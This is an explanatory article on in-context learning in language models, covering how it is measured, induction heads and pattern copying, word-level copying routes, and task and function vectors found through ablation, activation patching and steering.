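# Is in-context learning one ability or several? Pattern copying, task vectors and task recognition in language models

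## In-context learning and the ways it is measured

In-context learning (ICL) is an improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterward. Even so, if a user types a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case, the model often gets the new case right. Most researchers who write about ICL mean this use of examples, but the term covers more than that, as three prompts show.

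One test uses a string of random tokens that starts repeating partway through: *lamp seven crust violin moss lamp seven crust violin*. The best guess for the next token is *moss*, because *moss* followed *violin* the first time. Knowledge of the world doesn't help because the order is random.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives another prompt, *Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:*, for which the correct completion is *Cairo*. The examples show that the task is to name capitals, but *Cairo* appears nowhere in the prompt, so it has to come from training.

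The last is a list of film reviews with made-up labels:

```
A joy from start to finish -> foo
Dull, and at least an hour too long -> bar
The whole cast is superb -> foo
I walked out halfway through -> bar
I would happily see it again ->
```

When example reviews are labeled *positive* and *negative*, a model could ignore how the examples pair reviews with labels and classify the last review from what training taught it about those two words. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by using labels such as *foo* and *bar*. If *foo* marks the favorable reviews, the correct answer for a favorable last review is *foo*, and only the examples connect that word with praise.

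Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised the name "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The usual practice at the time was fine-tuning, or further training on thousands of examples of each task. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the prompt, as an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), or with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. In a footnote, they leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The term is still used loosely. The survey *The Prompt Report* (2024) uses it in Brown and colleagues' broad sense, but notes that practitioners often reserve it for cases where a model seems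 to learn something new.

### Two measures with one name

Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few worked examples of the task. Such a prompt has the form (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q, with N example inputs and their outputs followed by a query input whose output the model must supply. In the capitals prompt, N is 2, the query is *Egypt* and the correct output is *Cairo*. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models on 19 tasks, with ten example pairs in each prompt and 100 prompts per task.

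An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Guessing between foo and bar gets half the reviews right, while guessing at capitals gets almost nothing right. Examples can also help without teaching the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on queries from six simple tasks that it had answered correctly after ten examples. GPT-J got 5.5% of them right with no examples and 39.1% with ten examples whose outputs had been shuffled, so that inputs were paired with their correct outputs only by chance. Even wrong pairings show what kind of word is wanted, and few-shot accuracy includes this benefit.

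The token-loss difference starts from ordinary running text and needs no task at all. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L_t = −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

A confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero, and a surprise gives a large one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The token-loss difference compares the loss at two places in a text, averaged over many texts:

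token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Suppose a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 nats at the 500th, a difference of 0.4 nats. The model then typically assigns the right token a probability of about 5% at position 50 and about 7.4% at position 500, so 450 more tokens of context have made the right token roughly one and a half times as probable.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made this the standard measure in research on model internals, under the name "in-context learning score". They subtracted the loss at token 50 from the loss at token 500, so an improvement of 0.4 nats appears as −0.4. They chose these positions "somewhat arbitrarily", though token 500 is near the end of a 512-token context, and by token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear. They reached the same conclusions with other positions.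 They knew that few-shot learning was the more popular idea of ICL, but they preferred the loss measure because it did not depend on a choice of tasks. They also assumed that overall loss correlates, on average, with performance on specific tasks.

The correlation is probably not close. Olsson and colleagues found a token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats in nearly every model they trained, from two-layer models to one with 13 billion weights, but Brown and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy rose steeply with model size. The subtraction explains part of this discrepancy. A model with losses of 2.2 and 1.8 nats predicts far better at both positions than one with losses of 3.0 and 2.6, but both score 0.4. Olsson and colleagues also observed that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. A measure that starts at token 50 cancels out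 that advantage.

Ordinary text also gives a model many chances to predict tokens by copying, because names and stock phrases recur within a document. In the 41.7 billion tokens of training text that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of the tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same window of text. Later tokens have more earlier text to copy from, so a model that could only copy would still show a sizeable token-loss difference. It would also continue the repeated string perfectly, but it would fail on the capitals prompt, which doesn't contain *Cairo*. A model that copied badly but could recognize the capitals task from two examples would do well on few-shot accuracy and gain little between token 50 and token 500 of a novel. These are imaginary extremes, but Yin and Steinhardt found that in real models token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy depend on largely different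 components, and they recommended that researchers stop calling both of them ICL.

### What is inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Layers do not replace it. Each one computes something from it and adds the result, in the scheme that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

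h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (outputs of the attention heads in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP in layer ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector at a position is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components. This lets a researcher examine what any single component added.

Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, 448 in all. At every position, a head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. To update the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including the current one. The dot product is large when two vectors point the same way. The head then rescales these products and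 uses the softmax function to turn them into weights that add up to one. It averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each position's value contributes. Because the weights must add up to one, a head always attends to at least one position, even when there is no useful information to move.

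The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer processes each position separately. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming the information that attention heads have brought in and with recalling facts, such as the capital of a country.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which gives a finer measure than marking the answer right or wrong. If the logit of *foo* is 2 nats above that of *bar*, the model rates *foo* about seven times as probable. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) use "margin" for the gap between the logits of the correct label and the other label.

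### Three ways to intervene

Finding information in a model's vectors does not prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change something inside the model during a run and watch the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The usual form, mean ablation, replaces an attention head's output on each prompt with its average output over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to that prompt. Setting the output to zero is cruder, because later layers then receive vectors unlike any they normally process. If accuracy drops further than it does after ablating the same number of random heads, the model was relying on the heads removed. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss of a head that matters in the intact model.

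Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. With the film reviews, researchers can make a second copy of the prompt with *foo* and *bar* swapped throughout, run the model on both prompts, and copy one head's output from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts from *foo* towards *bar*, that head's output carried information about which label goes with which kind of review. Gao and Gao built many such prompt pairs, identical token for token except in one span.

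They also describe a way the method can mislead. When they copied the keys and values at all the label positions, in every layer, the answer flipped completely, and in one model the margin changed by 7.18 nats. This flip was guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the label positions store the task. The two prompts differ only at those positions, so once the patch has replaced everything that other positions can read from them, the rest of the computation must match the second run exactly. The same would be true of a transformer with random weights. A patch is informative only when it is narrower, for example when it covers only a few layers, or the values without the keys.

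Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. A researcher might compute a vector from many prompts that pair countries with their capitals, then add it while the model processes *Egypt:* with no examples. If *Cairo* becomes the likely continuation, the vector was enough to trigger the task. The control is a random vector of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb the output. Successful steering doesn't show whether the model normally uses that vector to do the task.

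### Answers inside and outside the prompt

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) defines a task as extractive if the exact tokens of the answer appear in the prompt, as they do with the repeated string. In an abstractive task, such as the capitals prompt, they do not appear, and the answer has to come from what the model retained in training.

The film reviews fit the scheme less well. The task technically counts as extractive because *foo* appears in the prompt. But *bar* appears there too, and a model can't choose between them by copying alone. It has to take the label from the prompt and use the understanding of reviews it gained in training to judge whether a sentence is praise.

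Copying can also produce correct answers on abstractive tasks, because when many inputs share the same few outputs, the right answer will often appear among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues tested this with a conventionally trained one-billion-parameter model on 34 abstractive tasks. Its average accuracy fell from 20.6% with ordinary prompts to 15.1% when they used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. On three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, it fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of the apparent success on those tasks depended on the answer appearing in the prompt.

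### Scores and constructs

People who design tests distinguish the score from the construct, the attribute that the test is supposed to measure. Two pupils might both get full marks on a page of small multiplications, one by memorising the times tables and the other by working each product out. A teacher may be content to say that both can multiply, but only the second pupil will get 37 × 48 right. Whether the page measured one ability in both pupils depends on what the teacher wanted to know and on how well the marks predict performance on other questions.

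Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference have both been called in-context learning (ICL), though a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Few-shot accuracy also counts a correct answer the same whether the model copied it, recalled it after identifying a familiar task, or worked out an arbitrary pairing from the examples. Different mechanisms do not by themselves mean that the scores measure different abilities. Deciding whether they do requires further criteria.

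## Pattern copying by induction heads

Researchers understand better how transformers complete the repeated string of random tokens than how they handle the capitals or the film reviews. To complete the string, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat the token that followed it. This is pattern copying, and an attention head that does this is an induction head. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, as the sequence A B C A B illustrates.

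The letters stand for any tokens. The model has just processed the second B, at position 5, and should predict C, because C followed B the first time. To copy C, a head must attend from position 5 to position 3. But the key at position 3 comes from that position's residual stream, which starts out representing C alone. Nothing there shows that B came just before. The circuit gets around this in two steps:

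1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 3 now holds "C, preceded by B", and position 2 holds "B, preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at position 5 from the current token, B, and compares it with keys that reflect the *preceding* token at each position. Position 3 matches. The head attends there, picks up a value that represents C, and adds it to the stream at position 5, which raises the logit of C.

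The second step uses the first step's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so a model can apply it to pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training.

Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit in which the early head attends from the second B back to the first B and copies the first B's position. The induction head then attends to the next position, which is again position 3.

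In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of how much of the head's work this description captures. In two-layer models, his team replaced each head's real attention weights with idealised ones, and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row (A B instead of B alone, in the sequence above) recovered another 10%. This left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in these tiny models.

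### How to score a head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as an attention head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the attended token's logit (copying). The test uses random tokens because in ordinary text a head might attend to a word only because it is a plausible next word.

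The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to the right place:

score(h) = (1/|I|) · Σ_{i ∈ I} A_h(i, j_i + 1)

Here A_h(i, k) is the attention weight that head h gives to position k when it updates position i. The set I contains the positions after the first copy of the random string, and for each i in I, j_i is the position of the same token in an earlier copy.

Suppose the string A B C appears twice, giving A B C A B C. The scored positions are 4, 5 and 6. From the second A, the head should attend to the first B (position 2). From the second B, it should attend to the first C (position 3), and from the second C, to the A at position 4, which followed the first C. If the head gives these positions weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its score is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly would score (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 3, or about 0.21. This baseline is high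 only because the sequence is short. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a string of 50 random tokens four times in a row, for which evenly spread attention would score below 0.02.

A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how much a head raises the logit of the attended token compared with the other tokens in the sample. Several later studies do without it and select induction heads by prefix matching alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this choice with a result from Bansal and colleagues (2023). When Bansal's team removed heads in order of copying score, starting with the lowest, the model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying score can't pick out the induction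 heads.

Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores in their models with more than 16 layers. These heads attend to the right token but make it less likely to be predicted. A study that selects heads by prefix matching alone would wrongly count them as induction heads.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points during training, ranging from a one-layer model without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, roughly between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth token, and then stayed at that level. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the training loss curve showed a visible bump. The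 ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" after it had already occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then.

Two things that happen together may share a cause, so the team also intervened on the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

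k_j ← σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

The model learns α during training, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The blend gives the induction head the information that a previous-token head normally supplies, without needing that head. If induction heads cause the jump, blended keys should make it appear in a one-layer model and appear sooner in a two-layer model, and they did both.

The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all in models with at most six layers. Each ablation set one head's output to zero while holding the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from the induction heads. For most other heads, ablation made the difference larger, probably because a model with damaged general knowledge of language has more left to gain from the context.

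Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model. For small attention-only models, they claimed strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference. For small models with MLPs, they had equally strong evidence that the heads contribute something, but weaker evidence that they contribute most of it. An MLP can depend on a head's output in ways that make a single ablation hard to interpret. For the large models, they had no ablations and relied on 14 or 15 snapshots of each model, which showed the same jump in the same window, and on the argument that nothing visible changes between small models and large ones.

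The rival explanation that worried them most was that the window might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time. More recent theory gives this worry some support. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies the first step of the induction circuit on its own, in a one-layer network that learns to output the previous token. The network can spread its attention over the whole sequence or put it all on the preceding token. With standard softmax attention, the best solution jumps from the first pattern to the second once the amount of training data passes a threshold. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the change is gradual.

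This result comes from a toy network and concerns the amount of data rather than progress through a single training run. Still, it offers a reason for the abruptness that doesn't depend on induction itself. Lavie and colleagues think that other ICL abilities, as well as induction heads, require previous-token copying. If they are right, several abilities could appear together once a model learns to do this, and the timing alone can't show that induction heads are responsible for all of them.

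Olsson and colleagues used ablations to show that induction heads produce the token-loss difference in small models, but they did not run a comparable test of few-shot accuracy.

### Fuzzy copying as a general explanation

Exact copying can't complete the film reviews, because the last review never appeared before. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed a looser rule:

[A\*] [B\*] … [A] → [B]

A\* is similar to A, and B\* to B, in the model's internal representation. A head that follows this rule finds an earlier item similar to the current one and predicts something similar to what came after it. The hypothesis was that such heads carry out most ICL in large models.

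Their main evidence was three heads in the 13-billion-weight model, which they selected as examples. All three passed the test on repeated random tokens. One copied text literally. When a sentence was given in English, French and German, another attended to the word in the earlier versions that corresponded to the next word of the translation. The third handled an invented task in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number from 0 to 3 for the type of pair. When the number was due, this head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different type.

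The third head does nearly what the film-review task requires. The last review resembles the earlier favorable ones, so the head attends to their labels and copies *foo*, which is the right answer. Researchers have since found other heads that match on a class instead of a token.

The capitals prompt is harder to explain with this hypothesis. *Egypt* resembles *Greece* and *China*, but copying what followed them gives *Athens* or *Beijing* rather than *Cairo*. The rule technically holds if *Cairo* counts as similar to *Athens* because both are capitals, but *Lima* and *Oslo* are similar to *Athens* in the same way, so something else has to link Egypt to Cairo. A rule that allows any kind of similarity is also very hard to refute, since almost any correct answer resembles the examples in some respect.

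*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) later extended ablations to larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing even a small set of induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, leaving the models close to random guessing. Performance on ordinary language tasks also fell substantially. Leaving the heads in place and blocking only their induction attention pattern reduced performance at least as much as removing them. The damage therefore came from losing the pattern matching rather than other functions of the same heads.

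Crosbie and Shutova's results show that few-shot accuracy in large models depends on induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues could not show. The results are weaker evidence for their conclusion that the heads match patterns in the fuzzy way. A few-shot prompt repeats its labels, separators and layout exactly, so heads that matched only identical tokens would also be useful there. Accuracy can also depend on these heads without being mostly due to them, and later comparisons with other kinds of head have given lower estimates of their contribution.

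Pouw and colleagues found a similar dependence in speech. They studied SpiritLM, which processes text tokens and speech tokens in one sequence. The prompt gave written sentences with recordings of each, followed by a new sentence for the model to speak. When they zeroed the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech, performance dropped sharply, while zeroing 50 random heads had little effect. Only 25 of the 50 speech heads were also among the top 50 for text, and zeroing the 25 specific to speech reduced performance about as much as zeroing all 50. The model therefore uses partly different heads to copy patterns in text and in speech.

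### Copying tokens and copying words

A person copying a phrase can go letter by letter or read each word and write it down whole, but only the first method works for a string of random letters. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models also have two methods, one for single tokens and one for whole words. They took the idea from research on reading. Some patients with brain injuries can no longer sound out letters but still grasp what a word means, and one such patient read CANARY aloud as "parrot".

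The researchers used activation patching to find heads that copy words. Their clean prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by a word or name of several tokens, such as *waxwing*, which splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. After a line break, the random string appears again, so the next thing to copy is *waxwing*. In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, leaving nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token of the clean run, just before *w* was due, and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted run. They then supplied *w* and measured the probability of *ax*.

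A head that copies one token at a time would have carried only *w* at that point. If its output makes *ax* more likely one step later, it was probably carrying the whole word. The concept-copying score of a head is this gain, averaged over 1,024 words and names, where c₂ is the second token of each:

concept copying(h) = average of [ P(c₂ with the patch) − P(c₂ without it) ]

For the token-copying score, random tokens take the place of the word, and the researchers measure the gain for the very next one, r₁:

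token copying(h) = average of [ P(r₁ with the patch) − P(r₁ without it) ]

Unlike the prefix-matching score, both of these measure an effect on the output.

Feucht and colleagues scored every head in four open models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b) on token copying and concept copying. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three. When *windowpane* was the next word to copy, heads with high token-copying scores attended to its first token, while heads with high concept-copying scores attended to its last, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. To check whether concept heads simply carry lists of tokens, the researchers also patched heads using sequences of several random tokens. Patching any head increased the likelihood of the second random token by at most a third of the largest increase for real words.

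The effects of single heads were tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of c₂ by 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, and the runner-up managed roughly a tenth of that. The ranking below the top head therefore depends on very small differences, and the ablations of whole groups are better evidence. For these, the researchers listed ten words and then began a second list, which gave the same words again or a translation, synonym, antonym or capitalised form of each. The model had to supply the last item. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows:

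| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Survives | Survives |
| Putting words in capitals | Survives | Survives |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Survive | Accuracy falls |

Nonsense copying and translation show a double dissociation, meaning that damage to one part of the model harms one task more, while damage to another part harms the other task more. Translation suffers more without concept heads, and nonsense copying shows the opposite pattern, so the results can't be explained by translation simply being the more fragile task. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because either route can copy them.

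Longer passages suggest what the remaining route does. After the researchers ablated the top 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b, they asked it to copy a literary sentence. The model kept the meaning but changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", left out a phrase and reordered the ending. Llama-3-8b, given a short Python loop, rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression. The other models also rewrote the loop, but their versions no longer did the same thing. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because that number brought out the effect without stopping the copying altogether.

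The separation was less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying, probably because more of its heads serve both purposes. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they noted that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion. They suggested that Pythia's two routes may still be partly fused. When they used only single-token words, removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b hurt translation less, so token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token.

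In every model, some heads copy both tokens and words. The head with the third-highest token-copying score in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such a head may copy the next "thing", whether token or word. The two routes are best understood as the ends of a range, with most of the strongest heads near one end or the other.

### Is translation copying?

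One of the translation prompts lists ten French words, ending with *saumons*, and then stops at item ten of the English list. The answer, *salmon*, is nowhere in the prompt, so the task counts as abstractive. Producing it also falls outside the strict definition of an induction head, which requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, here part of *saumons*. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and they guessed that later layers had to process its output further. The model still has to find the same place in the French list as it would for a word-for-word copy.

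Feucht and colleagues tested what information concept heads copy. They gave Llama-2-7b one prompt for translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and another for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they patched the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had transferred the word's meaning without its language. The effect was strongest when they patched 80 heads.

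Other attention heads, called function vector (FV) heads, can influence the output language. Their outputs make a model carry out a particular task. When Feucht and colleagues patched them in the same way from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model answered in English instead of Russian but kept the meaning of the German word. Patching from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese, however, failed to switch the output to Italian. Removing FV heads damaged translation too, as expected if the task needs both a meaning and a target language.

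Translation therefore includes a copying step, if copying covers retrieving a meaning as well as a token. That step identifies which word to translate, but not the task or the target language, and the English word itself has to come from training. This limits how far fuzzy copying can explain ICL in general, even on a task where copying heads are clearly involved. Copying and specifying the task are not fully separate, however. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also has the highest FV score, by a wide margin.

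## Task vectors and function vectors

To complete the capitals prompt, a model has to identify the task from *Greece: Athens, China: Beijing* and then find the capital of Egypt. If it does these things separately, some internal state should represent "name the capital" without depending on Egypt. In 2023 two research groups independently found states like this. When they moved these states into prompts that contained no examples, the model still did the task. A task vector is an internal vector that is computed from the examples and has this effect.

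### Overwriting a hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, expressed the idea as an equation:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

T is the transformer, S is the set of examples and x is the query. A is the part of the computation that turns the examples into a vector θ, and f is the part that applies θ to the query. Nothing in a transformer guarantees this division, because every layer can attend to both the examples and the query. To test it, the researchers had to keep the query out of A and the examples out of f. Applied to the capitals prompt, their procedure has three steps:

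1. Replace the real query with a dummy one, such as *Peru*, to get *Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Peru:*.
2. Run the model on this prompt and record the residual stream at the last colon after layer L. This vector is θ.
3. Run the model on *Egypt:* alone. At layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the colon with θ, then let the remaining layers finish.

If the model answers *Cairo*, θ must have supplied the task, because the second run has no examples. But θ can't have supplied the answer, because Egypt did not appear in the first run. The later layers read the country from its own position in the prompt. The researchers chose L by trying different layers on a separate set of queries, and the middle layers worked best.

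They tested seven models, with between 2.8 and 30 billion weights, on 18 tasks with single-token answers. The tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and facts. On average, the models kept about 80–90% of their usual few-shot accuracy when θ replaced the examples. With neither examples nor θ, they reached only 10–20%. On capitals, LLaMA-13B scored 17% with the query alone, 84% with θ and 86% with the examples. Some tasks transferred badly. When Pythia-2.8B translated English into Spanish, it scored 10%, 26% and 76% in the same three conditions.

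In an ordinary few-shot run, the later layers can still attend to the examples, so they might not need θ. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of verbs changing into the past tense, but inserted a vector for changing verbs into the *-ing* form. The model produced the *-ing* form 95% of the time. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

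### Summing the outputs of selected heads

The vector θ is the whole residual stream at one position, so it also contains some information about the dummy query and the layout of the prompt. Todd and colleagues built a more selective vector from the outputs of attention heads. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any information from the examples must pass through them to reach the last colon.

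The procedure starts with a set P_t of few-shot prompts for task t, all of which the model answers correctly. For each head h, the researchers average its output at the last token of these prompts:

ā_h(t) = (1/|P_t|) · Σ_{p ∈ P_t} a_h(p)

They then take a prompt p̃ with shuffled outputs, such as *Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:*. While the model processes it, they replace the head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measure the change in the probability of the right answer y:

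gain(h, p̃) = P(y | p̃, with ā_h(t) inserted) − P(y | p̃)

The FV score of a head is this gain averaged over many shuffled prompts and many tasks. The heads with the highest scores are the FV heads, and the function vector (FV) for a task is the sum of their average outputs on it:

v_t = Σ_{h ∈ H} ā_h(t)

H is the set of FV heads. It is the same for every task, and only the averages differ.

As a toy example, suppose a model has three heads and a residual stream of two numbers. On the shuffled prompt above, it gives *Cairo* a probability of 0.10. Inserting each head's average output has these effects:

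| Head | Average output on correct capitals prompts | Probability of *Cairo* after insertion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.4) | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.12 |

If the gains are similar on other prompts and tasks, heads 1 and 3 are the FV heads, and the function vector for capitals is (0.8, 0.1) + (0.3, 0.6) = (1.1, 0.7). Suppose the model processes *Egypt:* with no examples and the residual stream at the colon is (0.2, −0.5). Adding the function vector changes it to (1.3, 0.2). Hendel's procedure would have replaced (0.2, −0.5) with θ.

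Because shuffled examples already show what kind of word is wanted, a head that contributed only this information would gain little.

Todd and colleagues selected 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. FV heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, and some of them also behave as induction heads. The researchers assembled more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They added each function vector about a third of the way through the network and counted only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples. The results therefore show how much of an existing success the vector restores:

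| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + FV | No examples | No examples + FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Selecting heads worked better than adding GPT-J's average residual stream, which raised accuracy without examples to only 9.5%. Results also varied widely by task. In GPT-J without examples, the function vector for capitals restored 83.2% of the correct answers, while the one for past tenses restored 19.7%.

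### Function vectors in unfamiliar prompts

Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's function vectors in 20 other templates, with different prefixes and separators, because a vector that only worked in the original prompt layout might encode that layout as much as the task. The vectors raised average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%, although accuracy varied a lot between templates.

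They also tested the vectors in ordinary sentences. After *The word "x", means*, where x is the query word, GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. After *When you think of Netherlands,* it normally continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector it wrote about Amsterdam. The English–French vector sometimes made it translate the rest of the sentence as well, although the examples only translated single words.

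Some function vectors can even be combined by arithmetic. One task is to read a list of countries and name the capital of the last one. The researchers built a vector for this without using any examples of it:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

In GPT-J, this combined vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted from examples of the task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. Combining vectors failed on other tasks, such as translating the last word of a list into French, where the combined vector reached 6% and examples in the prompt reached 45%.

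### What a successful transplant shows

The existence of a task vector doesn't explain how the model forms or uses it, and Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that they had not explained this for θ. The capitals vector leads to *Cairo* after *Egypt* and *Lima* after *Peru*, so instead of reading the answer from a list in the vector, later layers must combine the vector with the query to find it. Function vectors stop working when researchers add them in late layers, presumably because too few layers remain to do this. Todd and colleagues therefore describe a function vector as a trigger for a procedure, much as a function's name in a computer program calls code stored elsewhere.

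The vector may also contain less than a full description of the task. When Todd and colleagues converted GPT-J's capitals vector directly into token probabilities, the top tokens were *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris*, *London* and *Madrid*. Perhaps the vector only makes capitals more likely in general, and the model picks the right one using the country in the prompt, such as *Egypt*. To test this, the researchers constructed new vectors that matched only the top 100 tokens of each original. For capitals, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. For antonyms, it reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Information about the kind of answer is therefore enough to get most capitals right, but very few antonyms.

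A transplant also doesn't show where the task came from. The examples may have identified a task the model learned in training, in which case the vector works like an address for stored knowledge. Or the model may have worked out the mapping from the examples, in which case the vector contains the result. Moving the vector should move the task under either explanation. Nearly all the tasks in the two original studies, such as translation and plurals, would have appeared many times in a model's training data, so the studies can't distinguish between the two explanations.

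Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted task vectors from three Gemma 3 models after different numbers of examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors extracted after more examples restored more accuracy. This doesn't show whether the models were recognizing familiar tasks or learning unfamiliar ones, because more examples would help with both.

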